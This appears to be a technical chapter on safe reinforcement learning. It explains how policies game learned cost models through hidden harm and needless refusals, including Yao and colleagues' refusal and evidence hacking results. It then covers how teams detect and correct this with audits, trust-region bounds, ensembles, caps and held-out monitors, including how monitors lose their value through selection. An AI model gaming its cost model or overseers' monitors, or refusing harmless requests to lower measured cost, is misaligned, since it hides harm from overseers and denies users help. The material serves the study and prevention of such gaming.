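Independent judges matter here because a cost model's errors can't be detected from its own scores. Chittepu and colleagues, for instance, plot the harmfulness of individual answers using scores from a cost model they trained themselves. If that model scored a harmful answer as harmless, the answer would appear on the safe side of the plot.

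### Meeting the cost by doing nothing useful

A policy can also keep its cost low by doing no useful work. The delivery robot has no collisions if it stands still. In Pan and colleagues' Atari game, some policies rewarded for surviving while firing few shots used a bug that froze the plane at the start. A language model can similarly keep its cost low by refusing requests.

Refusing a dangerous request lowers the true cost along with the proxy, so it isn't gaming. But if the cost model wrongly gives a harmless answer a high cost, for instance because the answer contains alarming words, refusing lowers the proxy cost while the true cost stays at zero. If the cost model gives refusals strongly negative scores, needless refusals can even offset harmful answers elsewhere through safety compensation, leaving the model both overcautious and unsafe.

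Yao and colleagues studied needless refusals in their image task. Their crudest reward gave these points:

| Question | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

A model that could identify every harmless question would earn more reward by answering them. When a model is unsure, refusing earns more if it estimates the chance of risk at above one third. In the training set without ambiguous questions, 36% of questions were risky, so refusing everything earned an average of 0.12 points and answering everything lost an average of 0.12. The reward also deducted 0.01 points per word, which further favoured short refusals. In the corresponding test set, only 25% of questions were risky. When the researchers included ambiguous questions, for which refusing always earned more, the smallest model's hacking rate, as measured by the judge,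 rose from 42.6% to 48.1%.

An improved reward slightly penalized refusals of ambiguous questions and gave points for words shared with a reference answer. On the set without ambiguous questions, hacking by the smallest model fell to 25.5%. The next version added points for mentioning objects in the image, to encourage answers based on the image, but hacking rose at all four model sizes, reaching 27.7% for the smallest. A keyword check awarded these points from a list that averaged 19 items per image. Naming one item earned about 0.17 points, 17 times the deduction for an extra word. A model could collect the points by inserting object names without using them in its reasoning, which Yao and colleagues call evidence hacking.

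On a separate task with questions about charts, they replaced the keyword check with a large vision-language model, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether evidence points help depends on how reliable the check is. That is plausible, but the comparison changed the task as well as the check. They also used the large model as the judge, so part of the small improvement may come from answers that this model tends to score highly.

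In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else, with a further deduction for long answers. The judge found hacking in 45% to 68% of answers, depending on the algorithm and the model's size. Algorithms exploited the same flaw to different degrees. GRPO, which rescales each reward relative to other answers to the same question, had rates of 48% to 53%, while RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, had rates of 67% to 68%. Because this reward directly favors a template refusal, the test doesn't show how often templates arise with realistic rewards.

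Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also count overcautious answers as reward hacking. They say that training on a learned reward usually improves answers at first, but as training continues, the policy exploits the reward model's weaknesses and its answers become repetitive or too cautious.

These results are also about rewards, and a constraint may change them. The crudest reward in the image task gives credit for every refusal of a risky question, however few harmful answers remain. Under a constraint on harm with a positive budget, the extra incentive to refuse ends when the average cost falls to the budget, and the helpfulness reward then favours answering. But if the budget is zero and costs are non-negative, any harmless answer that the cost model scores above zero puts the policy over budget, so λ keeps rising until the policy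 refuses those questions too.

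## Detecting and correcting a gamed cost

A team that suspects gaming needs a judgement of harm that it trusts more than the proxy. Such judgements usually take a lot of work. Someone may have to watch hours of video of the delivery robot, or a doctor may have to read a language model's answers about drug doses. The team can check only a few episodes this way, and has to combine those checks with the proxy scores for the rest.

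### Auditing the current policy

An audit estimates the true cost in four steps:

1. The team runs the current policy and records the proxy cost of every episode.
2. It picks some further episodes at random and measures both costs in them, using the trusted method for the true cost.
3. It averages the true cost minus the proxy cost over the checked episodes.
4. It adds this average error to the average proxy cost from step 1.

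In the three-action example, the policy always chose a hidden harm with a proxy cost of 0.1 and a true cost of 1. Every checked episode shows an error of 0.9, so the estimate is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, ten times the budget. The random choice in step 2 is essential because a team that checked only episodes with high proxy costs would find false alarms but hardly any hidden harm.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimate a confidence interval that makes no assumptions about how the proxy works. With n checked episodes and N others, the 95% interval extends to either side of the estimate by

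1.96 √(s_e²/n + s_p²/N),

where s_e is the standard deviation of the error and s_p that of the proxy cost. Suppose the delivery robot's bumper sensor averages 13 collisions a shift over 1,000 shifts, and video of 50 further shifts shows an average of 4 collisions that the sensor missed. If s_e is 2 and s_p is 4.5, the estimate is 17 ± 0.6. The true counts vary more than the errors do, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the 50 checked shifts alone would give an interval of ±1.4. To match ±0.6 without the sensor, someone would have to watch about 250 shifts.

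The proxy helps only if it still tracks the true cost, and gaming can destroy that relationship. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with inaccurate predictions the interval can be wider than the one from the checked cases alone. If the two costs vary equally but independently, for example, it is about 41% wider. The remedy is to give the proxy a weight w:

estimate = w × (average proxy cost) + average of (true cost − w × proxy cost).

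*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that, for any fixed w, this estimate is right on average even if the proxy is biased. Setting w = 1 gives the original audit, and setting w = 0 ignores the proxy. *PPI++* selects w automatically.

A team can also work out beforehand how many shifts to check. Suppose it wants a 90% chance of detecting that the robot exceeds its budget by 1 collision a shift, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. With plentiful sensor records, it needs about 35 checked shifts, compared with about 215 if it ignores the sensor. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives general formulas for such calculations and warns that a team that treats predictions as trusted labels will plan too small a sample.

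These intervals, like the t-test for released policies, are unreliable when the harm is rare. If 1% of episodes contain a hidden harm, an audit of 50 episodes has about a 61% chance of including none of them and wrongly confirming the proxy. An audit needs about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The trusted method can also be wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton distinguish a reward model's mismatch with its labels from the labels' mismatch with what people want, as when labellers choose answers that only appear to match their intent. An audit measures the gap between the proxy and the trusted judges' labels, so it can't detect a harm that both the proxy and the judges overlook.

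### Why old labels do not suffice

Even correct labels from an earlier policy can underestimate the proxy's error on a new policy, which may choose hidden harm more often. Because labels are expensive, a team will be tempted to reuse them anyway. Suppose the earlier policy chose hidden harm 1% of the time, so the proxy's average error was 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If the team allows for this error by lowering the proxy budget from 0.1 to 0.091, the new policy will choose hidden harm 91% of the time, and its true cost will be 0.91.

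Reweighting the old episodes to match the new policy's behaviour works in principle, but only about ten of 1,000 old labels would concern hidden harm, and those ten would get nearly all the weight. If the earlier policy never chose hidden harm, the old data would have no such episodes to reweight.

Language models show the same problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* compares a proxy reward model's preferences with those of a larger model treated as the true standard. The proxy agreed with the larger model on 75.9% of pairs when the answers contained only tokens supported by the proxy's training data. When answers contained at least one unsupported token, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The share of unsupported answers grew as the policy trained against the proxy, so the proxy became less reliable over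 time.

### How much repair is enough

Once an audit has exposed a hidden harm, the team can raise its proxy cost. Let x be the proxy cost of hidden harm in the three-action example, with everything else unchanged. Per unit of proxy cost, hidden harm adds 0.7/x to the reward and open harm adds 0.8, so the policy chooses hidden harm over open harm until x passes 0.875. Up to that point, it chooses hidden harm with probability 0.1/x, which is also the policy's true cost.

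| Proxy cost x of hidden harm | Best policy | Measured proxy cost | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | always hidden harm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | hidden harm 33%, safe 67% | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | hidden harm 17%, safe 83% | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.32 |
| 0.85 | hidden harm 12%, safe 88% | 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | open harm 10%, safe 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

Raising x to 0.6 removes more than half of the error and five sixths of the harm, but the true cost still exceeds the budget by two thirds. The measured cost is 0.1 in every row, so only another audit can show whether the repair brought the true cost within budget.

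The repair doesn't have to be perfect. With x at 0.9, the cost model still underestimates hidden harm, but the policy no longer chooses it and stays within the true budget. But how much error a team can tolerate depends on the rewards. If hidden harm earned as much reward as open harm, the threshold would be 1, and the policy would exploit any underestimate.

### Relabelling and retraining

The most direct correction is to label the current policy's episodes, retrain the cost model with them and resume training the policy, as Dai and colleagues did in the three rounds of Safe RLHF. Harmful answers fell sharply over those rounds, but the results don't separate the effect of fresh labels from that of further training.

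Controlled evidence is scarce. Research on over-optimisation mostly uses a set-up introduced by Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" model labels the data for smaller proxy models in place of human judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that Gao and colleagues found that more training data and larger proxy models can reduce over-optimisation. But they kept the proxy fixed while the policy trained and left repeated rounds of labelling to future work.

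New labels may raise x only part of the way. Suppose the network can't distinguish hidden harm from certain harmless answers, and 60% of the labelled answers that look like this are harmful. The network will then score all of them at about 0.6. The true cost will still be over budget, and the policy will also have to limit its harmless answers of this kind.

Fully correcting one error in the proxy cost may lead the policy to exploit another. Suppose the example has a fourth action, with a reward of 0.85, a true cost of 1 and a proxy cost of 0.2. The original policy never chooses it, because hidden harm yields more reward, so an audit of that policy contains no examples of it. When the team corrects the cost of hidden harm to 1, the new policy chooses the fourth action half of the time and has a true cost of 0.5. The team therefore needs a new audit after every round of correction, and it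 can stop only when the audited cost of the latest policy is within budget.

Each audit also needs labels that the cost model hasn't trained on, since its errors on its training labels would look too small. Holding some labels back solves this but leaves fewer for training. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) instead divide the labels into several parts, train a model on all but one part, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat this for each part, so every label is used for both training and measuring errors. They report that this consistently gives more statistical power than setting aside a fixed share of the labels.

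### Staying close to a trusted policy

A team may know from experience that an existing policy is acceptably safe. If the proxy worked well for that policy's behaviour, it should also work for similar behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, formalise this idea for rewards. They require the proxy and true rewards to be positively correlated (r > 0) over the states and actions the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the trusted policy earns.

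They measure the distance between policies with the χ² divergence,

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ_0(s, a) − 1,

where μ(s, a) is how often the new policy visits state s and takes action a there, as a share of all its steps, and μ_0(s, a) is the same share for the trusted policy. The sum runs over all pairs of state and action. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the new policy's true reward. Treating a cost as a negative reward turns it into an upper limit on the true cost:

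true cost ≤ trusted policy's true cost + (σ_c/r) × [(rise in proxy cost)/σ_p + √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here, σ_c and σ_p are the standard deviations of the true cost and the proxy cost under the trusted policy. The theorem assumes that the new policy does only things that the trusted policy sometimes does.

Suppose the trusted policy in the three-action example chooses the safe action 94% of the time, open harm 5% and hidden harm 1%. Its true cost is 0.06 and the correlation r is 0.93, so the proxy looks good. For the policy that always chooses hidden harm, χ² is 99 and the limit on the true cost is 1.08, close to the actual value of 1. For a policy that chooses hidden harm 2% of the time and the safe action 93%, the limit is 0.071 and the true cost is 0.07. A constraint that keeps the limit at or below 0.1 would reject the gamed policy and allow the small change.

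The limit has to be used differently for costs than for rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, which is enough for their goal of doing no worse than the trusted policy. But a cost has to stay within a budget, and a policy can improve on the trusted one and still be over budget. A high enough reward can also outweigh a fixed penalty on distance from the trusted policy. For both reasons, the distance should be part of the constraint.

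Developers of language models already penalise departures from a starting model, but they usually compare only the probabilities of actions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This differs from χ² in two ways. First, the KL divergence grows slowly when a policy makes a rare action common. For a policy that always chooses hidden harm, the KL divergence is 4.6 if the trusted policy chose it once in 100 episodes and 9.2 if it chose it once in 10,000, while √χ² rises from about 10 to 100. Second, comparing actions misses effects that build up over time. An insulin policy that gives slightly less than the trusted one at every step takes nearly the same actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

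Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on proxy rewards that led to hacking. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose. For single-turn answers from a language model, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visits.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
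|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The glucose task most resembles a missing safety cost, because its proxy mainly rewards saving money on insulin while the true reward measures the patient's health. Penalising distance between actions left the patient no better off than under the trusted policy. The χ² penalty on visits achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, and a similar share in the traffic task. In the pandemic task, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions, it achieved only 11%. The best policy there probably behaves very differently from the trusted one, so a method that stays close to the trusted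 policy can't find it. All these figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a team without access to the true reward couldn't have picked.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. They derive a formula for that worst case, which leads to a tighter limit than the original theorem. Translated to costs, and measuring each cost in standard deviations from its average under the trusted policy, it is

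true cost ≤ r × proxy cost + √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy cost)²).

For the policy that always chooses hidden harm, this is exactly 1 in the original units. In experiments, the robust method had better worst-case returns than the original method and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are partly expected, since the method trains for the same worst case that the test measures.

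They also found that the original method undertrained the network that estimates distance by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. As a result, policies visited states that the trusted policy never did, and the theorem does not cover such states. Training the network longer greatly reduced these visits.

Both methods depend on r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. An optimistic value can disable the protection. If the team estimates r from 50 labelled episodes of the trusted policy, there is a 61% chance that it will see no hidden harm. The two costs then agree perfectly, r appears to be 1, and the distance term vanishes. The limit for the policy that always chooses hidden harm falls to about 0.1, and the team accepts that policy.

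Another option is to keep the policy close to the cost model's training data rather than to a trusted policy. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, gives the lowest possible value to any token that the data do not support and leaves all other values unchanged. The policy can then move far from its starting point as long as the data support its actions. In tests with three sizes of proxy model, BSPO reached the highest gold reward of the methods compared. The equivalent for a cost is to assign the maximum cost to every unsupported action. This does not protect against errors on supported actions, where the proxy still got about a quarter of pairs wrong.

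### Caution under uncertainty

Another approach distrusts the proxy wherever there are signs that it may be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and also collects reward scores from several annotators. The learner ranks actions by

average value/(1 + k × uncertainty),

where the uncertainty is a weighted sum of the networks' disagreement and the annotators' disagreement, and k sets the degree of caution.

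Singha tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and traps that gave a misleading reward. In the last 100 episodes, a standard learner visited the traps about 4,290 times and the cautious one 274 times, a reduction of 94%. CPO visited them 4,301 times, as we would expect if its cost didn't cover the traps. But the cautious learner's average reward was only 1.23, which suggests that it seldom reached the goal. Another set of results for a grid of the same size lists 141 visits for the standard learner and 10 for the cautious one, so the relative reduction is more informative than the counts. The annotators were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well human disagreement would flag a trap.

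The formula makes uncertain actions look safer when it is applied to a cost, because it divides the cost by a larger number when uncertainty is higher. The same happens if the learner applies the formula to reward minus λ times cost and the result is negative. With k × uncertainty = 1, for example, a score of −2 improves to −1. For a cost, the learner has to add the uncertainty instead, as Wu and colleagues did with their cost networks.

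Suppose ten cost models score hidden harm, and one gives it 1 while the other nine give it 0. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Adding two standard deviations to the average gives 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.875, so the policy still chooses hidden harm and has a true cost of 0.143. Adding three gives 1.0, and the policy's true cost stays within budget. Using the highest of the ten scores has the same effect. But under either method, a harmless action that one model wrongly scores 1 also gets a 1.0, so the policy has to ration it as if it were harmful.

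If all ten models score hidden harm at 0.1, they agree and the correction is zero. Singha's method assumes that the expected error is at most some amount that grows with uncertainty, which can fail when the models share the same errors. The BSPO experiments included two methods that each used four reward models, one penalising disagreement and the other taking the lowest score. Both still over-optimised, probably because all four models overrated the same unfamiliar answers. Liu and colleagues likewise found that an ensemble gave only a limited improvement over the starting language model.

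*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to the answers a policy currently favours, while still fitting the human preference data. The equivalent cost model would assign high costs to whatever the policy chooses, unless the labels show it to be safe. Because this method doesn't depend on disagreement between models, it could catch a harm that every ordinary cost model misses. It could also make the policy give up useful behaviour because nobody has labelled it, a serious drawback when the budget is close to zero.

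### Capping how far a proxy is optimised

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests the method mentioned earlier, which uses Lagrange multipliers to hold a proxy reward at its "proxy point", the level where it stops being reliable.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy reward measured how much a reply's wording overlapped with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automatic text measures as the true standard of quality. As training raised either proxy, this average first rose and then fell. Because the two proxies were correlated, the pair of proxy levels that gave the highest average differed from the levels found by considering each proxy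 separately.

The most successful version kept both proxies at their joint proxy points and otherwise stayed as close as possible to the original model. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. A version that maximised the rewards under upper limits also did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They also found suitable targets within a single run by searching while the policy trained. Every version needed some access to the true standard, which was easy to get in this experiment because no human judged the replies.

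The later BSPO experiments, which used larger models, were less encouraging. The constraint held the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing. This can happen because policies with the same proxy score can have different true values, as the gamed policy and the best policy under a correct cost do in the three-action example.

A budget already limits the pressure on a proxy cost, so capping the reward is more useful under a cost constraint. In the example, the best policy with a correct cost earns 0.28. If the team limits the average reward to 0.28, the true cost can be at most 0.08/0.7 = 0.114, because each unit of harm brings at least 0.7 more reward than the safe action. Limiting the reward of each action to 0.5 wouldn't help, because an action with hidden harm would still earn more than the safe action and use little of the budget.

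The cap on average reward works here only because a policy cannot earn more than 0.2 without causing harm. In a realistic task, a policy can also earn more by becoming more skilled, and the cap would prevent that too. The team also needs trusted labels to know what an honest policy can earn.

Stopping early is a simpler version of the same idea. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes indicators for halting training before performance collapses, and Moskovitz and colleagues mention repeated checks by human raters as a simple but expensive option. To apply this to a safety cost, the team would audit the policy at intervals and stop training when the estimated true cost exceeds the budget. Choosing the checkpoint with the best audit result requires wider confidence margins, as any such selection does.

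### Tighter budgets and additional costs

If the cost model records a known fraction of a harm, a tighter budget can compensate for the unrecorded part. In the three-action example, the proxy records a tenth of hidden harm, so a proxy budget of 0.01 limits the true cost to 0.1. The policy earns 0.27, close to the 0.28 possible with a correct cost. But if the proxy cost of hidden harm were zero, the policy could choose it every time under any budget, even a budget of zero. Once the team has repaired the cost model, so that x = 1, keeping the budget at 0.01 would allow open harm only 1% of the time and needlessly reduce the reward to 0.21.

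Adding a second cost with its own budget can limit hidden harm when tightening the first budget can't. Suppose the first sensor scores hidden harm at 0.1, a second scores it at 0.8, and the team requires each average cost to be at most 0.1. The policy can choose hidden harm at most 12.5% of the time. Averaging the two sensors would give hidden harm a cost of 0.45 and allow it up to 22% of the time under the same limit. Separate budgets are therefore safer than a combined score, though harmless actions that either sensor overrates will also use up some of that sensor's budget.

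The benefit depends on the cost models missing different harms. If two cost models each miss 10 out of 100 kinds of harm, chosen independently, there is a 67% chance that they both miss at least one of the same kinds, which is enough for the policy to exploit. With three such models, the chance that all three miss the same kind is below 10%. Independence is hard to achieve when the models learn from the same labels or start from the same language model. For the same reason, a shield that relies on the original cost model will not block the harms that model misses.

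### Measures kept out of training

A second sensor can also serve as a monitor, which the team reads but never uses in training. In the example, the monitor would show an average of 0.8 for the policy that always chooses hidden harm, while the training record would show 0.1. Adding the second sensor to the constraint would prevent most of this harm, but the policy would then settle at whatever level of harm both sensors allow, and neither reading would reveal the remaining harm. A team with several measures therefore has to decide which to train on and which to reserve for monitoring.

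*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with human judgements held out from training, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) states that OpenAI's automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. If grades don't depend on the reasoning, training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look harmless, so it stays more useful as evidence of gaming.

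A monitor can lose its value even if it is never part of the training signal. Suppose 5% of training runs produce an honest policy, 90% produce a gaming policy that the monitor detects, and 5% produce a gaming policy that it misses. A team that trains once and releases the policy only if it passes has a 5% chance of releasing a gaming policy. If the team instead keeps retraining with new random seeds until a policy passes, that chance rises to 50%, because retraining selects for policies that pass the monitor. It is more useful to respond to a failed check by finding out which harm the cost missed. The team should then test the corrected policy on labels that weren't used in the repair.
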